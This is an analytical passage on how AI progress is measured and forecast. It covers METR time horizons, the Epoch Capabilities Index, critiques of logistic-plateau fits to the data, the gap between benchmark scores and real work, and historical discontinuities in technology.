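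This logistic curve is unrelated to the one in the sceptic's argument. Its horizontal axis shows task length, and it describes a single model on a single occasion. METR then plots each model's h against its release date to produce its familiar chart. The fitting does not use release dates, so the method does not force the points on that chart to follow an exponential, a logistic curve or any other shape.

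The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time a task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, so a model's chance on any one of them can be higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

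### How a small gain in accuracy becomes a large gain in length

A task with many steps shows how a percentage and a time horizon can give opposite impressions of the same progress. Suppose that every step must succeed and that a model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what came before. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its 50 percent horizon is the number of steps H at which p^H equals one half:

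H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 steps |

Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the horizon, H, ten times as long, though the change would hardly show on a chart of accuracy. When errors are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. The horizon can therefore keep growing without limit as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

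If a model's error rate per step halves every year, from 10 percent to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, its accuracy rises from 90 percent to 95, 97.5 and 98.75, and appears to level off. But its horizon, the number of steps it can complete with a 50 percent chance of making no errors, roughly doubles each year, from about 7 to 14, 27 and 55. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress appear to slow even while the length of task that models can complete is growing exponentially.

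The horizon can grow without limit only if the error rate keeps falling toward zero. If the error rate never fell below half a percent, the horizon would never exceed about 138 steps.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumption that each step is equally reliable. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Every model except the two smallest was nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models that could see their own earlier errors became more likely to make new ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, didn't have this weakness. When models had to do all the steps in a single turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps.

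METR's data also depart from the simple formula in how the 80 percent horizon compares with the 50 percent horizon. If a model were equally reliable at every step, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. For Opus 4.6, it was about a tenth. This is probably because some tasks are much harder for AI than others that take people just as long. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts were independent and had the success rates predicted by METR's kind of curve, this would have happened in only about 60 percent of cases. A longer horizon may therefore mean that a model makes fewer mistakes, or that it has learned to do kinds of tasks it used to fail every time.

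### How much the hours can be trusted

Estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain because few tasks are long enough to test them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure of about 12 hours literally.

METR's research note contains a stranger example of this sensitivity. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people under 15 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model passed all of them, its 50 percent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve now fell more steeply and reached 50 percent at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16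 hours were unreliable. Its November update added harder tasks, on which the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that four in five individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In November 2026, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for this uncertainty and including the failed human attempts that METR had left out. Including the failures made the horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. If the human times had been consistently too long or too short by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would have shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less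 than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more reliable because it depends on ratios between horizons. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles too, and the line on a logarithmic chart shifts upwards without changing slope. Errors change the doubling time only if they grow or shrink with the length of the task, and there are two reasons to suspect that they do. First, stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. Second, most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) accepts that a consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025.

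The doubling time matters more than the exact number of hours for judging whether growth is slowing, but a claim that AI can now do a particular day's work depends on the number of hours.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

Epoch AI, a research group, does without human times. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that a test which has become too easy can give way to a harder one without breaking the series. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

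score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When C equals D, the score is 50 percent. The table of test scores at the start of this section uses the same formula, with D = 3 and α = 2.

If the same model has taken two benchmarks, its scores can be used to compare their difficulty. Suppose that α is 2 for both, and the model scores 88 percent on the easier one and 50 percent on the harder. The formula puts the model's capability one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and equal to the harder one's, so the harder benchmark is one unit more difficult. Another model that scores 50 percent on the harder benchmark is therefore one unit more capable than one that scores 50 percent on the easier benchmark, even if the two never took the same test. Ho and colleagues applied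 this reasoning to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched all the scores at once.

The scores cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving α also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of zero and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The published ECI uses different reference points, which are 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 according to *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic AI evaluations.

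Percentage differences on the ECI are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. GPT-5 is 15 percent above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published scale and more than a third above it on the original one. Proportional growth rates on such a scale also change with the choice of zero, so they can't be used to check for a logistic curve.

Ho and colleagues also found that capability on their scale predicts METR's horizons fairly well, accounting for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula is

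horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The estimated time horizon is just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, where METR's data give about 4, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, where METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the estimated horizon by 40. A straight line on the ECI therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, so steady progress on one chart and an explosion on the other may be the same progress.

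A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

### Whether equal distances are equal gains

On METR's chart, a move from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same vertical distance as a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two moves are equally hard for AI. They estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI from the results of 26 models, and allowed difficulty to rise with the time a task takes humans along a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

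The curve was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so tasks in that range that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4.

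Despite this finding, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. Their own estimates of each model's ability, rescaled to fit the chart, nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line assumption had mostly averaged out the flat stretch, so its chart may show ability on these tasks better than it shows horizons in the strict sense. They warn, though, that the same relationship may not hold for tasks longer than those in the current collection. Another flat stretch there would make a modest improvement in ability look like a leap, and a steep stretch would make a large improvement look like a stall.

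A broader objection is that benchmark data can only rank models. A model that scores 60 percent is probably better than one that scores 40, but not necessarily one and a half times as good, and its lead isn't necessarily equal to a lead of 90 over 70. The ECI turns scores into distances, but those distances depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise along the same logistic curve, however shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, someone could squeeze one part of the capability scale and expand another, adjust the benchmark curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores.

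Benchmark designers also influence the distances on the vertical axis, because they aim for tests that separate current and upcoming models. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two. A trend across such tests partly reflects what their designers thought worth testing.

Measuring capability by task length in hours doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing a scale. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, that one step would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. If it were proportional to the logarithm of hours, the step would be about 1.3 doublings, which is large but not extraordinary. The logarithmic scale seems far more sensible, but the test results don't establish that it is correct.

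This objection is strong against claims such as "twice as capable" and weaker against claims about the hours themselves. Twelve hours of a programmer's work is twice as much as six, and an employer may care about exactly that. A change of scale can also hide a slowdown in progress, but not a halt. If new models stopped beating old ones on tests that still had room for improvement, the line would go flat on every scale.

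### Whether test results carry over to work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they need no knowledge of a company's past decisions and no cooperation with colleagues. METR compares the times people take on them to those of a new employee or a freelancer. Its researchers found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged all of the work instead of relying on an automatic check. AI companies can also train models on anything a program can check, so models may get more practice at test-like tasks than at ordinary work.

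Horizons also differ between kinds of task. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen. METR still found similar exponential trends across these fields. A critic in Transformer gives these trends little weight as confirmation, because many of the other tests, like METR's, rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and because AI companies train hard for all these tests.

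Naam bases his case against the capability charts on figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He extended METR's measure to newer models by converting their ECI scores into time horizons, and compared these with what the two companies reported about AI's success on their own work. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The ratios were 33 and 41 when Naam instead converted the scores of the same models that each company had reported on. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

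Part of the larger gap probably comes from the conversion. The 27 hours that METR measured in November is a 50 percent horizon, and a model's 80 percent horizon is always shorter. If the ratio between the two were the same as for Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon would be between two and three hours, about 12 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This calculation is rough because the newer models and tasks may behave differently, but it suggests that tests overstate performance at work by a wide margin, though perhaps by less than a factor of 133.

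Naam's critics raise the same doubt about relying on the ECI. They also suggest that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some tasks in the comparison may be impossible. Impossible tasks greatly affect a horizon measured at 80 percent success. If 15 percent of requests at every length were impossible, a model would have to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent were impossible, even a perfect model would have a horizon of zero. The same tasks would distort a horizon measured at 50 percent success much less, so a comparison at that level would be more informative.

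*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21 percent.

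So models are also improving rapidly at work that a program cannot mark. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra also gives some support to the reply that Anthropic is ahead, although a success rate twice as high cannot be converted into a horizon. None of this refutes Naam, because a freelance project comes with a brief that an outsider can follow, while work inside OpenAI may depend on months of shared history. Even on the freelance projects, the best model fell short of the human standard more than half the time. The index is also a percentage, so it will flatten as it nears 100, like any other benchmark.

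METR's November update included tasks with no simple right answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

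Horizons on checkable tasks can grow much faster than performance elsewhere, and reinforcement learning may explain why. In this method, a model practises and receives rewards for success, which works best when a computer can check the answer at once. A computer can't immediately check whether a research direction is promising, and the outcome may take months to appear. But Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, and a count of zero useful designs doesn't show how close a model came to producing one.

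## Whether AI progress has begun to level off

Early in 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found that its inflection point had already passed. Unlike most predictions of a plateau, theirs included a date, which makes it easier to check. METR has since measured enough newer models to show whether growth slowed around that date.

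The dispute began with METR's best-known finding, reported in March 2025, that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold each year. On a logarithmic chart, the models lay close to a straight line. METR also tried a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, but both fitted much worse. METR considers a logistic curve a poor fit too, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that ceilings fitted to early data are unstable.

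### A bend in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is a model's 50 percent horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The numbers δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and its position in time. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. If that was right, absolute growth had been slowing for eight months by the date of the preprint, 9 February 2026.

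Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts of exponential growth were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said that data alone could not rule out either possibility. The ICML conference version, *Position*, keeps that modest aim in its abstract, but its title makes the much firmer claim that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The modest aim requires only that a sigmoid fit about as well as an exponential, while the title's claim requires it to fit better, for reasons that have to do with AI and not the scoring method.

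### Errors in minutes and errors in proportion

The sigmoid does fit far better on Ge and colleagues' own measure, the average squared gap between each model's horizon and the curve, with the gap measured in minutes. The sigmoid scored 27 and METR's exponential scored 340, where lower is better.

Measuring a curve's error in squared minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Suppose a curve puts every horizon at half its measured value. For GPT-4, which METR then estimated at 5.4 minutes, the curve is off by 2.7 minutes, or about 7 when squared. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, it is off by 86.5 minutes, or about 7,500 when squared. The same proportional error counts about a thousand times as much for the newer model. METR instead fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which makes halving a horizon an equally large error for every model.

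METR's line was bound to have a larger squared error in minutes than a curve fitted to minimise that error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also scored each curve on the same data they had used to fit it, which tends to favour the sigmoid because it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two.

The uncertainty in the estimates is a statistical reason to prefer logarithms here. Ordinary least squares in minutes makes sense if every model's estimate is uncertain by about the same number of minutes. METR's range was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The second range is about 40 times as wide in minutes, but both extend roughly a factor of two in each direction, so the uncertainty is nearly constant on a logarithmic scale. The sigmoid's typical miss is about five minutes (the square root of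 27), which is suspiciously small when the most important estimates could be wrong by hours.

On a logarithmic scale, a model from 2019 has as much influence on the fitted line as one from last month, so a recent slowdown hardly moves the line. METR's exponential accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But because horizons had grown from seconds to hours over the period, a curve that had begun to bend in the last few months could have fit nearly as well. The best way to check for a slowdown was to wait for more models.

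### The ceiling that the curve implied

Ge and colleagues do not state where their sigmoid levels off, but the inflection date is enough to estimate it, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, from July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. Half the ceiling is therefore a little over 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours.

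GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already covered more than four fifths of that distance, leaving only about half an hour of progress for all later models. Claude Opus 4.5 came out the same month, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. METR published that estimate on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but Opus 4.5 is not among the 15 models.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was above the ceiling, but its range started at 110 minutes, so the model's true horizon could have been below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours and, Cotra reports, a range starting at 5.3 hours. METR had changed its tasks between the two estimates, and that change alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion also puts it at about 5.3 hours, so Opus 4.6 fits under it only if its true horizon was at the very bottom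 of the range. By November, with a harder set of tasks, the best public models had reached 27 hours, about eight times the original ceiling.

The sigmoid also fits older models badly. With that ceiling and inflection date, it can match the 2025 horizons only if it starts out growing by roughly 0.8 percent a day. Such a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds in March 2023, whereas METR measured more than five minutes. This error would be obvious on a logarithmic chart, but it adds only about 26 squared minutes to a total squared error of about 410 across all 15 models.

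Astral Codex Ten ranks the curve first in a mock hall of fame for trends that people wrongly expected to flatten. This is a little harsh, because the researchers had said they were not making a forecast. But they also wrote that recent progress clearly fitted the linear part of the sigmoid and that the inflection point was in the past. Those claims were about what had already happened, and later models contradicted them.

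### When improvements multiply

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. In their account, base models improved exponentially while companies enlarged them and fed them more data, until the cost became prohibitive. Training models to reason, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then took over as the source of growth. They expressed this as

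h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where b is the ability of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, each following its own sigmoid over time. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. When they fitted this formula to METR's data, base ability had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning had one still to come, on 6 June 2026.

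They chose multiplication because reasoning is worth little without a good base model and worth a great deal with one. It also allows a new technology to keep the total growing after an older one has stalled. Their theorem describes this pattern in a simplified case. Take k technologies whose sigmoids have inflection points at equal intervals α, where α is at least 2, and multiply them together:

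f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard sigmoid. The theorem divides the history of f into phases:

- Up to time 0, f grows like e^(kx), to within a factor of five.
- Between time 0 and the last inflection point, at kα, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

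Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as continued exponential progress, but with a base that shrinks as one technology after another levels off. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A single standard sigmoid grows at the rate 1 − σ, which falls from 1 to 0. With k technologies, the growth rate of the product therefore starts at k, drops by about 1 as each technology passes its inflection point, and ends at zero. The example below has three technologies, with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12.

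| Time | Growth rate of the product | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.98 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 5.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, the growth of a plain sigmoid can only slow down, and the same is true of a product of plain sigmoids. The product in the theorem therefore can't reproduce the trend in METR's horizons, whose growth had been speeding up. In January 2026, using its revised tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

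In the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted, growth can speed up before it slows down, because of the "1 +" in the bracket. While r is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and reasoning adds almost nothing to growth, however fast r is rising. Suppose γ₂ is 100 and r starts out growing at a rate of 1. When r is 0.0001, the bracket grows at a rate of only 0.01. The rate reaches 0.5 when r is 0.01 and 0.82 when r is 0.1, then falls to 0.49 at r = 0.5 and 0.10 at r = 0.9. The fitted model is more realistic than the theorem's, since a base model without reasoning still has some ability, but the theorem's account of steadily slowing growth doesn't apply to it.

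Both versions must level off eventually because each contains a fixed number of technologies, each with a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the model has a plateau built in unless significant breakthroughs happen, and they leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely. They read METR's straight line as a bet that breakthroughs will keep coming. This is probably the most useful idea in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the date of any inflection point.

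The fit itself adds little support. The version with sigmoids had an error of 204 squared minutes, compared with 2,875 for exponentials and 512 for flexible curves called splines. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible than exponential growth within their model. But the exponential version includes METR's plain exponential as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero, and METR's curve had an error of 340. A more flexible model should not fit eight times worse than its own special case. This probably happened because the fitting procedure aimed to maximize the probability of the AI models' passes and failures, and a curve can do that well while still having a large error in minutes.

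The sigmoid version also has six adjustable numbers for 15 models, only about half of which bear on the reasoning curve. Ge and colleagues therefore extrapolated an inflection point four months in the future from very few data points, and they gave it no margin of error.

Their long-term forecast from this model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. Both curves were probably too low even before that date. A time horizon that doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5's would reach about ten and a half hours by then, but METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already higher than that in February.

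### Testing curves on later data

Other sceptics relied on benchmark percentages. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 blog post, examines four benchmarks that the management professor Ethan Mollick had presented as evidence of exponential growth, and finds that logistic curves fit them better. On GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of human experts, the exponential would have passed 100 percent in April 2026. This is a sound objection to fitting exponentials to percentages, but the ceiling in a logistic fit to such scores still reflects the limits of the test rather than those of AI.

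Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided that problem by using four measures without a fixed maximum: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared eight candidate curves on each measure. Three were a single straight line, a pair of separate straight lines for reasoning models and for the rest, and a straight line that could break and continue at a different slope. The other five curved upwards, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola.

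Epoch AI scored the curves on data it had held back. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024, measured the curve's error on models released in the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. It also scored predictions over shorter and longer periods, but had chosen six months in advance as its main test. Fitting noise doesn't help a curve with many parameters score better on such a test, because the noise in later data will be different. Epoch AI's main conclusions held when it repeated the exercise with four ways of selecting models.

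Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, with WeirdML the exception. On those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate.

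Scores on WeirdML followed a single straight line, which means steady progress rather than a plateau. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and does not allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up there because companies have not trained models for such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other areas.

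None of the eight candidates had a ceiling, so the study could not compare a logistic curve with an exponential. Epoch AI had constrained the five upward curves so that they could not bend down. The broken line and the pair of separate lines could become shallower, and would have done so if progress had slowed after reasoning models arrived, but they became steeper. The study could still have missed a brief slowdown in the second half of 2025, because the broken line, as Epoch AI describes it, allows only one change of slope, and the fit may have placed that change at the acceleration of 2024.

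The test also benefited from some hindsight. Epoch AI fitted the curves without the later data, but it drew up the list of curves in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had been important. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them.

Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both attribute the recent growth to reasoning models, but they disagree about whether it had started to level off. The data up to April 2026 better support Epoch AI's position.

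### The trend by November 2026

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. That is nearly twice as fast as the original estimate of seven months. The new figure falls between METR's January estimates of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, so it confirms the faster pace but doesn't show that growth is still speeding up.

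The choice of tasks affects these numbers. When METR revised its collection in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered the horizons of GPT-4 models and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The new estimate still had an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. ErnestScribbler's check of the doubling time covered errors in the human times, but could not show how a different selection of tasks would have changed the result.

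Comparing horizons across versions of the test can produce a false slowdown. The measured horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 27 hours in November, which is only 1.2 doublings in about nine months, or one every 7.7 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its range, the same calculation gives a doubling every 3.8 months. The February figure is too uncertain to show which rate is right, and the two measurements used different tasks.

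Part of the earlier acceleration might be an artefact of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a modest gain in ability could have carried models quickly through that range in 2023 and 2024. But the fast growth continued beyond 30 minutes. On METR's revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

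There were hints that gains in reliability were slowing. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, pointed out that horizons at 80 percent success had risen quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier, slower trend. At that level of success, Opus 4.6 lay on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, though its 50 percent horizon had jumped. One reader took the difference as evidence that the latest 50 percent estimates were noisy. The post's author preferred to wait for more models, which was reasonable given how few there were. Naam's numbers from inside OpenAI are another reason to doubt that the 3.6-month figure describes progress on ordinary jobs.

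### A later slowdown

The evidence refutes the claim that AI progress passed an inflection point in June 2025. Models exceeded the implied ceiling within months. METR's doubling time in late 2026 was shorter than its original estimate, whereas a logistic curve past its inflection point should have had less than half its initial proportional growth rate. The exponential forecast with a seven-month doubling time was also too slow. Ge and colleagues were right that exponential forecasts are fragile, but they expected them to overestimate progress.

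All of this evidence is consistent with a sigmoid that has a higher ceiling and a later inflection point, and there is reason to expect growth to slow eventually. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the fast growth to reinforcement learning. When this training used only a small share of a company's computing, the company could increase it many times over at little extra cost. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing. The post therefore forecast that horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

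*Large language models are not improving exponentially* suggests that horizons may be lengthening partly because companies spend more on each task by letting models run for longer. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, the leading model cost about 8 dollars per attempt, while one of the weaker models cost 28 cents. Growth that depends on increasing spending per task will slow when spending grows more slowly, although cheaper computing could postpone that.

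Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI progress is speeding up rather than levelling off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't fully assess these findings because Anthropic had METR redact parts of the report.

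*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown that had not appeared by November 2026. Its estimate of the doubling time at the start of the year was about 3.5 months, almost the same as METR's estimate in November. But the forecast also covered 2027, and a slowdown that began late in 2026 would barely show yet in a trend fitted to several years of models.

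## Progress that comes in jumps

METR's time horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Fitting a smooth trend line means treating a jump like that as noise. But if progress really comes in jumps, any smooth curve, logistic or exponential, may be the wrong thing to fit.

People use the word "jump" for three different things. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by a research group that studies the future of AI, has examples of each.

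The atomic bomb was a sudden advance in explosive power. It released thousands of times as much energy for its weight as earlier explosives, with no intermediate steps.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a threshold crossing. It raised the top speed for crossing the ocean to 106 knots, several times that of a ship. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years, and their range had been growing. In 1919 it became long enough to cross the ocean non-stop.

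Other jumps are artefacts of measurement. Two machines for cleaning cotton, from 1747 and 1788, each look like more than a thousand years of progress at once. AI Impacts suspects that historians may know too little about earlier machines.

After a sudden gain in ability, a forecaster should study the new method, because the old trend is a poor guide. After a threshold crossing, the underlying trend (in this case, the range of aeroplanes) may still be a good guide to what comes next. An artefact gives no reason to change the forecast.

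### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the jump is 95 years:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

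For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. It calls a jump robust if the new value is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend, which is a matter of judgement.

The survey covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a large, robust one. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps, and those jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these frequencies as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

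The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend assumed beforehand. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially. If they had been growing along a hyperbola, which climbs faster, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead. The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a text of more than about 1,400 words would have crossed the ocean faster by ship.

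AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found none in image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, won a major competition. The AlexNet finding is based on only two earlier years of competition data.

A bigger problem with applying this yardstick to AI is that, on a fast trend, a jump of several years requires an enormous improvement. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, a model ten years ahead of its time would need a time horizon about 145,000 times as long as expected. If the expected horizon were one hour, the model would have to complete tasks that take a person more than 70 working years. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was worth roughly eight months of progress at that pace but took two and a half, so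 it counts as a jump of about half a year. That is far too small to count by AI Impacts' standard, but it would matter a great deal to anyone planning a year ahead.

### Steps and waits

In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis used 14 technologies from four markets to test whether a technology's performance follows a single S-curve. They found that performance instead tended to stay flat for long periods and then improve sharply. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or never crossed.

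In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They tested it on 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries.

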